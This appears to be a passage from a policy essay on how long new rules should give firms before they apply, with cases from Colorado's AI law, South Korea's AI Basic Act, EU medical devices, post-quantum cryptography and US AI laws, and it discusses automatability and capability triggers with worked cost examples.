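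Weiser had offered only a promise, in the letter accompanying the October draft, to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapted. Crenshaw objects that the letter doesn't define such violations or bind the office in future, so a firm can't plan around it. If Weiser lacks the power to move the date, Crenshaw wants him to say so publicly and write the promise into the rules.

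Whether a firm has to comply at all could depend on the final rules. The law covers a tool only if its output materially influences a decision. Under the October draft, the state would presume this whenever the decision-maker had looked at the output and reached a matching decision, although the firm could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Crenshaw argues that the presumption would apply even to a loan officer who agreed with the tool for separate, good reasons. A bank that uses Tarn's scores only as a cross-check might not learn until late December whether its duties begin in January.

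Consumer groups worry more about what the rules will require than about when they take effect. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), written with two consumer and children's organisations, argues that legislators had already weakened the law considerably to help businesses. The groups therefore want the state to interpret the remaining rights broadly and to make clear, for example, that a company can't escape the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

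The two sides disagree most about how much data a refused applicant should see. The October draft would make companies name each source of the data they used, including data brokers. If someone else held the data, the company would have 15 days to list everyone who had it. Crenshaw says this may be impossible for firms with long chains of suppliers, and wants them to disclose only general categories of sources. EPIC and its partners reply that people can't correct an error in data they haven't seen. In October EPIC complained that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility.

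The Chamber has a good case for more time to trace data through suppliers, since firms can't know how far to trace it until the final rules appear. Its case is weaker for the basic notices, which the legislature spelled out in May. A twelve-month delay for everything would treat the two alike. If it worked as the Chamber hopes, Colorado residents wouldn't get the rules' full protection until late December 2027, almost 23 months after the original date.

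Until 2030, if Weiser thinks a violation can be fixed, he must also give the firm 60 days to fix it before taking action. This doesn't apply to firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, so a company that deliberately ignores the deadline risks facing action without those 60 days.

### Was it worth preparing for Colorado's first law?

Waiting for the law to change probably does not make sense for many firms. If the law is replaced rather than repealed, some of the preparation may still be useful. Suppose Tarn would need to spend 100,000 euros on the first law, or 160,000 in a rush, but only 40,000 on a narrower replacement. If q is the chance of such a replacement, the expected cost of waiting is 160,000 × (1 − q) + 40,000q, which is less than 100,000 when q is above 50 percent.

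By late 2025, a firm could reasonably have thought the chance was that high, because the governor disliked the law, industry was campaigning against it and the legislature had just moved the date. The lack of preparation among firms that waited then became an argument for changing the law, so by waiting they may have helped to get it changed.

This cost careful firms money. In the example, a firm that prepared early spent 60,000 euros more than it needed to. Some of that spending might still be useful, since a bank that has listed all its AI tools and tested them for bias knows more about its legal risks. But a competitor that did not prepare still has the money and can use it to improve its product or lower its price.

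### South Korea: duties without fines

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, about 13 months before it was due to apply. As in Europe, much of the detail came later. The science ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but released it on 8 September, which left firms four and a half months to study a text that was not yet final.

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready for the law. The sample was small, and firms that felt unready may still have been able to comply. But the result is believable, because the law applies to firms of every size and the ministry had still not made clear which systems counted as "high-impact" and so faced the heaviest duties. One legislator proposed delaying the Act until January 2029.

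The government kept the January 2026 date but paused enforcement. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry can still act in some cases, including loss of life and human-rights violations. The second category could be broad. For example, a hiring tool that systematically rejects women might well violate their rights, so its maker can't be sure that the ministry won't act during the pause.

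Some firms wanted the duties themselves suspended. The ministry rejected this on 24 December 2025 but promised to enforce the law flexibly, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The firms had a point, because a pause on fines still leaves them with some legal risk, such as a dispute with a customer. The ministry has also said only that it is deferring fines, not that it will never impose them for violations during the pause.

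Critics say the pause goes too far. According to ministry documents quoted in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025), the measure should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium." Min was writing about the September draft, before the ministry had decided how long the pause would last. Min thought that most oversight of AI would have to come from data protection law.

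The charge is fair about the fines, and the government's own words support it. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and according to Lee only a few kinds of violation lead to one. A large company would hardly notice that amount, so the pause probably changed its behaviour less than the word "moratorium" suggests. A small startup gains more from the pause because a fine would hurt it more.

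The AI Basic Act's duties are also limited. Lee gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. Under the act, xAI would only have to mark such images as AI-generated. Korea punishes people who make and distribute them, but under a separate law on sexual violence. Earlier fines under the AI Basic Act would therefore have done little for the victims.

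A pause makes waiting cheap because Tarn can do the work during the pause for 100,000 euros instead of rushing, though it runs some risk while it is in breach. If that risk is worth 10,000 euros, the expected cost of waiting is (1 − p) × 110,000 euros, where p is the chance of repeal, and waiting saves money when p is above 9.1 percent. If the risk were worth 60,000 euros, perhaps because banks refused to buy an unlawful tool, the threshold would be 37.5 percent again. So a pause works best in markets where customers care whether a product is legal.

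One advantage of the pause over Colorado's approach is that firms know what the law requires and that it already applies, so they have less reason to hope it will disappear. The ministry has also set up a help desk and published guidelines, which should help firms that want to comply but don't know how.

The ministry promised that the pause would last at least a year but set no end date, so the earliest it can end is 22 January 2027. In July 2026, Lee thought an extension was possible but argued against it. Lee would prefer the government to phase in enforcement, with higher fines.

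### Medical devices: more time for firms that had applied

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after scandals over faulty breast implants and hip replacements. It requires stronger clinical evidence than the earlier rules. Makers of most devices above the lowest risk class also need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor approved by national authorities. The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Manufacturers could keep selling many older devices under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest.

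By 2022 it was clear that most manufacturers would not have new certificates in time. The European Commission gave the figures when it proposed an extension in January 2023. Manufacturers held nearly 23,000 old certificates in April 2022. By October, assessors had received only about 8,100 applications under the new rules and issued just under 2,000 certificates. At that pace, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the number of old certificates.

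The real gap was smaller than it appeared, because one new certificate can replace several old ones and manufacturers had no plans to renew some products. Even so, both assessors and manufacturers seem to have been behind. There were too few assessors, and an assessment often took more than a year. But many manufacturers hadn't applied yet, and more assessors would not have fixed that.

Hospitals risked losing devices they needed. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, more than half of the responding companies planned to drop some products. Children's heart specialists feared losing special balloon catheters they use on newborns with heart defects. Such devices sell in small numbers, so the cost of a new certificate can easily exceed what a manufacturer earns from them.

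These plans are weaker evidence than actual withdrawals. Manufacturers routinely drop old products, and the association was campaigning for changes to the rules. The EU also had no complete public register of devices on sale, which makes it hard to say how many were withdrawn because of the regulation. But a hospital can't easily wait a year for a missing catheter, so it made sense to act before there was better evidence.

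The EU passed the extension in March 2023. It gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, manufacturers had to bring their quality management into line with the new rules and apply to an assessor by 26 May 2024, then sign an agreement with one by 26 September. The device had to remain safe, and its design and purpose could not change significantly.

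In May 2024, manufacturers that had not applied lost the right to keep selling their old devices. This test is clearer than the one the United States used for car emissions in the 1970s, because anyone can check whether a manufacturer has applied, whereas US officials had to judge whether a company had made a good-faith effort.

The conditions still have weaknesses. Filing an application proves little about the device, and a firm might submit a poor application just to meet the deadline. The second condition also depends on the assessor. A small manufacturer may be ready to sign but unable to find an assessor that will take it on, and would then lose the right to sell its product for reasons it can't control. Like grandfathering, the ban on significant changes discourages firms from improving old devices until they have new certificates.

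### How conditions change the bet

Suppose complying with the law again costs a manufacturer 100,000 euros, of which 30,000 is for the first steps, such as a proper application. If the manufacturer takes these steps in time, it can spend the other 70,000 later at a normal pace. If not, it must leave the market and loses 300,000 euros in sales.

If p is the chance of repeal, taking the first steps and then waiting has an expected cost of 30,000 + 70,000 × (1 − p) euros, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 300,000 × (1 − p) euros. Doing nothing is cheaper only if the chance of repeal is above 87 percent. So a firm that has doubts about the law will usually start anyway, and it still saves 70,000 euros if the government repeals the law later.

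A conditional extension only works once firms know the conditions. Between 2017 and 2022, device makers had no such extension to aim for, and many faced much the same bet as firms in Colorado. Those that had waited then got several more years in return for an application. The conditions gave them a reason to start in 2023 but carried no penalty for having waited.

### What early preparation is worth

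The table shows the cost of each response, in thousands of euros, for two firms in the invented example. By the original deadline, one had prepared fully and the other had done nothing.

| The government's response | Firm that prepared early | Firm that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the date and enforces it | 100 | 160 |
| Postpones the same duties | 100 | 100 |
| Replaces the law with a narrower one | 100 | 40 |
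| Pauses enforcement | 100 | 110 |
| Extends on conditions, which the firm then meets | 100 | 100 |
| Extends on conditions, which the firm does not meet | 100 | 300 |

The early firm pays 100,000 euros in every row, so any government help for late firms reduces the early firm's advantage. Only the narrower law leaves the early firm clearly worse off than the firm that waited. But even when their totals are equal, the firm that waited could use its money for something else in the meantime.

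Early firms can also lose in ways the table leaves out, as the device makers show. A certificate under the 2017 regulation lasts at most five years. A manufacturer that got one for a high-risk implant in March 2022 would have to renew it by March 2027, nine months before a slower competitor needs its first. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the five-year limit. If the proposal became law in time, the early manufacturer would not need that renewal.

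## Is a two- or three-year wait too long for AI?

A maker of heart catheters can expect its product to look much the same in three years, so a long lead time lets it gather evidence about a design it already knows. AI developers can't count on their products staying so similar. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having players work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

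That took eight months, a third of a two-year lead time. If a parliament had adopted a rule in March 2026 and given firms until March 2028 to comply, the models it had in mind would have been out of date within the first year. But a test score doesn't measure harm, and a model that is better at puzzles may still refuse just as many good borrowers. How outdated a rule becomes during a long wait depends largely on what it covers.

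### Rules for products and rules for models

The loan law covers a type of product and limits its wrong decisions. By 2033 Tarn's tool may run on a kind of model that nobody has built yet, but a wrongly refused applicant will suffer the same harm, and the regulator can count the errors in the same way. Faster progress mostly makes the limit easier to meet. So the main risk of a long wait is that the limit becomes too lax, which a later step can correct.

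A rule for the most capable models has to identify them. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, lists several compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

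In 2023, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, so a threshold at that level covered only rich companies. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross it. If the price halved every two years, the same training run would cost $25 million by 2027. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

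But a price test does not fix the threshold's other weakness. Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model below the threshold may therefore be more dangerous than one above it.

The AI Act's history suggests that rules for particular uses of AI last longer than rules for particular technologies. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add separate duties for general-purpose models. But hiring and credit scoring were high-risk uses in the proposal and still are.

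Product rules also have a gap. Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a general chatbot and asks whether to grant it. The chatbot is doing the same job as Tarn's tool, but its maker didn't sell it as a loan tool and may not know that anyone uses it as one. A rule for a product type works best when people buy a separate product for each job, which general AI models make less common.

Another option is to keep the definitions out of the statute. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to use definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a law. They also want governments to build expertise and testing capacity before they need them, because that takes years too. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and AI companies very little of it.

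Building capacity early seems sensible whatever one thinks of the rules that might follow. Flexible definitions are more of a trade-off, since firms can't easily plan around a definition that may soon change. An agency can also use its flexibility to loosen a rule, as one did with American fuel economy standards.

### Hospitals, banks and AI laboratories

AI models may improve faster than the places that use them change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. In medicine, for example, they note that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could safely become faster. In an earlier essay for the Knight First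 Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. ARC-AGI-3 has checkable answers, so the jump to 79 percent may exaggerate how soon a model could take over a job like running a hospital ward.

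If hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, a two-year lead time is less worrying for them than the test scores suggest. Suppose banks adopt a new loan tool at a steady rate over five years. After two years 40 percent of them use it, and the average over those two years is 20 percent. The harm during the lead time is then a fifth of what it would be if every bank had used the tool from the first day. Slow organisations also need more time to make the changes a new rule requires.

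An AI laboratory is in nearly the opposite position, because it can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. It also runs the model on servers it controls, so it can add a safeguard for all users at once. In the cost-of-haste model, more harm per month and a lower cost of hurrying both imply a shorter lead time. The argument is weaker for duties that require new science. If nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, working longer hours doesn't guarantee that a laboratory can do it by the deadline.

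Slow adoption also protects the public less than the calculation implies. A bank that already uses Tarn's tool may get a completely different model in an overnight update, without making any decision. Procurement doesn't slow down people who want to misuse AI, so a hospital that takes six years to replace its computer systems may face attackers who adopt a new model in a week.

### A test case: the switch to new cryptography

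Governments have been preparing for one threat of this kind on a very long timetable. Much of the cryptography that protects messages, payments and software updates relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody is known to have built one large enough, but in 2022 the US government set a goal of moving its systems by 2035 to **post-quantum cryptography**, which relies on different mathematics.

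The switch has two official timetables. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the dates for national security systems, mainly military and intelligence networks, and lists them in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). An executive order of 22 June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers the most important systems of other federal agencies. *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, from the testing laboratory atsec, adds the date for product certification.

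| Date | What must happen | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases use post-quantum cryptography | National security systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Certification closes to new products without it | Makers of security products for those systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Equipment that cannot support it goes out of use | National security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Systems use it to agree on secret keys | Other agencies' most important systems |
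| 31 December 2031 | Its use becomes mandatory | National security systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems use it for digital signatures | Other agencies' most important systems |
| 2035 | Every system has switched | National security systems |

The NSA allows exceptions to most of its dates. The order also directs officials to propose a rule that would bind government contractors from the end of 2030. The order doesn't define which contractors the rule would cover, as the law firm Wiley points out in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). It sets no deadline for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, unless they are also contractors.

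Some of this timetable is well designed. It starts with new purchases, where the change costs least, and leaves the replacement of old equipment for later. According to atsec, the certification programme also puts fully compliant products at the front of its testing queue. When assessors are scarce, this is an inexpensive way to reward firms that prepare early.

Guidance arrived late here as well. Agencies had to submit their plans for switching to post-quantum encryption by 22 October 2026. *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) reported on 27 October that NIST, the US standards agency, had published a planning guide, probably too late to help much with those plans.

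The June order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). On 2 December, the NSA urged those responsible for national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed faster migration the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), but they set no common date.

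The reason became clearer three days later, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards. Even so, both companies moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due to finish earlier.

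The schedule was designed for the threat from quantum computers, and AI has since created another. Without details of the weaknesses, outsiders can't tell whether 2030 is slightly or much too late. But two companies that know the details decided not to wait that long.

Data can also remain exposed after the end date, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it later, once they can break the encryption. If a bank sends customer records under the old cryptography in December 2030, and the records must stay secret for ten years, that cryptography has to hold until December 2040. Switching in 2031 doesn't protect records that someone has already copied. A long lead time handles this kind of harm badly because the harm can't be reversed.

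On the other hand, the years of preparation were useful. NIST had published its main standards in 2024, so they were ready to switch to when the warning came. The EU could not have brought forward its high-risk AI rules like this, since most of the standards did not exist. A long timetable is much less dangerous if the standard is ready at the start, because the government can then bring the deadline forward in an emergency.

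How much shorter the wait can be depends on who has to change. Anthropic and OpenAI have many skilled engineers and fairly new systems. A hospital with twenty-year-old equipment probably can't finish by mid-2027, whatever the NSA advises, and a rushed change could shut down systems that patients need. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users, according to Otto.

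The new cryptography may not last for ever either. Earlier that week Anthropic had published separate research that left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new standards over the long run, though it found no practical way to break them. For this reason security officials now stress that organisations should be able to replace their cryptography easily. A regulator could require systems whose cryptography the owner can change with a software update. The work firms did during the lead time would then keep its value even if the standard changed again.

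### Three months, a year or no notice

California and New York gave AI laboratories much less time. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties applied from 1 January 2026, about three months later. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

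New York's RAISE Act has similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. That wait of about a year is much shorter than the 40 months that makers of high-risk systems now have under the AI Act.

Three months was probably enough in California because the largest laboratories already published frameworks of this kind. The law mainly stops them from abandoning the practice or ignoring what they have published. A short lead time would be much harder to defend if the law had set a new technical limit that no laboratory could yet meet.

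Both laws also require yearly reviews. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one based on 10²⁶ operations. In New York, a new state office is to report annually. These reviews don't make the rules stricter by themselves, since the California legislature must still vote for any new definition and developers decide what their frameworks contain. A developer may even weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

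The federal government has acted much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, with no lead time. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system in which companies would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

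An instrument like this acts quickly enough to deal with a model that turns out to be dangerous in June, when a duty that begins two years later would come too late. But a firm can't design its next model to meet a requirement it hasn't seen, and in November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Customers also lose a product overnight, which is a serious problem for a hospital or bank that has built its own systems on it.

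An emergency power therefore works better as a supplement to a timetable than as a replacement. The power would be easier to accept if the government published the grounds on which it may stop a model and the conditions for restoring it.

### Starting when compliance becomes cheap

A legislature could tie the start of new duties to an event instead of a date. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes an **automatability trigger**, under which a law would begin to apply only once AI can cheaply do the work the law requires, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. AI will be able to do more of this work as it improves. The paper's two authors usually disagree about how much AI regulation is needed, and the trigger is partly an attempt to find a rule both can accept.

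Suppose experts charge 80,000 euros to test a loan tool in 2027, and a law on such tools takes effect once software can do the same test for 10,000 euros. If the price halves every year, the law starts in 2030. If it falls by three quarters every year, the law starts after eighteen months. The law therefore starts earlier if AI progresses faster, which wouldn't happen with a fixed date. This price trigger also helps small firms, because it lowers the cost for everyone, whereas a compute threshold only exempts those below it.

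The paper illustrates the idea with a hypothetical bill that would fine anyone who exports certain dangerous AI models without permission. The bill would cover a model if its training compute cost more than $10 million and it either made an untrained person at least 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so. Currently, assessing whether a model meets these criteria is mostly done by human experts.

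The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to tell whether the bill covers a model, while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of harmless models and missing no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to all affected firms on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per model, and summarise its reasoning for a human reviewer. The figures are all placeholders, but they help show where the difficulties lie.

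The first difficulty is proving that the test is accurate enough. A test that missed 1 percent of dangerous models would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching 299 in a row. To be reasonably sure that the miss rate was below 1 percent, the Secretary would therefore need the test to catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. It is hard to see where 300 such models would come from, or why anyone should build them. The paper acknowledges that such measurements are difficult.

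Even a test that meets the standard would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It would flag all or nearly all of the dangerous ones, along with 1 percent of the 990 harmless ones, or about 10 more. About half the flagged models would therefore be harmless, and human experts would have to sort them out at the same cost per model as before.

The trigger also covers only part of the cost. In the example, it limits the cost of finding out whether the law applies. A firm whose model is covered still has to keep it from leaking, which may require guards and locked rooms as well as software. The paper acknowledges that AI agents can't provide physical security, and that no software can shorten a required six-month wait before a model's release.

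### How firms could game the start date

The companies best able to build the automated test are likely to be AI laboratories, which the law would regulate. A laboratory that wanted to delay the law could keep its test to itself or charge $11,000 for it. Firms that sell compliance software would have a motive to speed it up, because the law would create their market, and they might exaggerate how accurate their tests are.

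Both sides would then lobby the Secretary, who decides "in their reasonable discretion" whether the conditions are met. The airbag rule showed what can happen when the industry pressures an official who can move a deadline. A Secretary who disliked the law might never make the determination, and the sample wording sets no date on which the duties would begin without it.

A backstop date, like the one in the Commission's original plan for the high-risk AI rules, would fix the worst of this. The decision could also go to a body with less stake in the result, which could keep its test models secret so that vendors can't tune their software to them. The paper suggests ways to speed up development of the tools, such as subsidised computing and a promise to buy them once they work.

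Firms could continue to game the rules after the law takes effect. The paper suggests that firms which properly use an approved tool might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied, but it warns that a firm might give the tool incomplete or misleading information to get a clean result. The regulator would have to inspect some of these firms in the ordinary way, much as road tests now check laboratory results for diesel cars.

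A more basic objection is that AI may become dangerous before compliance becomes cheap. If models can help someone make a pathogen in 2027 but the automated test isn't ready until 2029, the law starts two years too late. The paper concedes this, and says the value of the trigger depends on whether policymakers are more afraid of acting too early or too late. Waiting for cheaper tools seems reasonable for paperwork duties on small firms. It seems a poor bet for catastrophic risks, because waiting saves firms a limited amount of money but the possible harm has no such limit.

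### Starting when a model reaches a dangerous ability

A capability trigger ties the start of a duty to the risk. For example, a laboratory might have to tighten its security once its model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a weapon. Laboratories whose models can't do this would not have this duty, however much compute they had used.

But a duty that starts only when the danger appears leaves no lead time. If a laboratory needs six months to secure its systems, it has to begin six months before the model becomes dangerous. The trigger therefore has to sit below the dangerous level by the amount of progress expected in that time:

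trigger level = dangerous level − monthly progress × months needed

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 50 points on some test of weapons knowledge and laboratories need six months to prepare. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the duty should start at 20 points. If they rise by 10 points a month, it should start at −10, which means covering even a model that scores zero. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by nearly 10 points a month between March and November 2026. Dangerous abilities may improve more slowly, but a trigger based on last year's pace could easily come too late. When progress is this fast, it is safer to apply the basic security duties to all large developers from the start and use the trigger for the more expensive ones.

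Capability triggers are also subject to the ratchet effect, because a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its model takes on a costly duty. It might test less thoroughly, or stop before it has found the best way to get the model to show the ability. Outside testers can reduce this problem, but they need access to the model before release and enough time to examine it.

A law could combine the approaches by starting a duty when compliance becomes cheap, when AI reaches a warning level of ability, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Stalling on one condition would not prevent the others from triggering the duty. Firms would know the latest date on which the duty could begin but not the earliest. EU lawmakers chose to avoid that uncertainty when they fixed the dates for high-risk systems. The uncertainty is easier to justify for a few large laboratories that can see their own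 test results than for forty banks that can't.

The discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses worked a little like a capability trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI tested unreleased models, found an ability that threatened other people's systems and reported it, and the government changed its advice. But the companies chose to run those tests, and they say in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A laboratory that doesn't test will have nothing to report, so a law with a capability trigger also needs a duty to test that applies before any model reaches the trigger.
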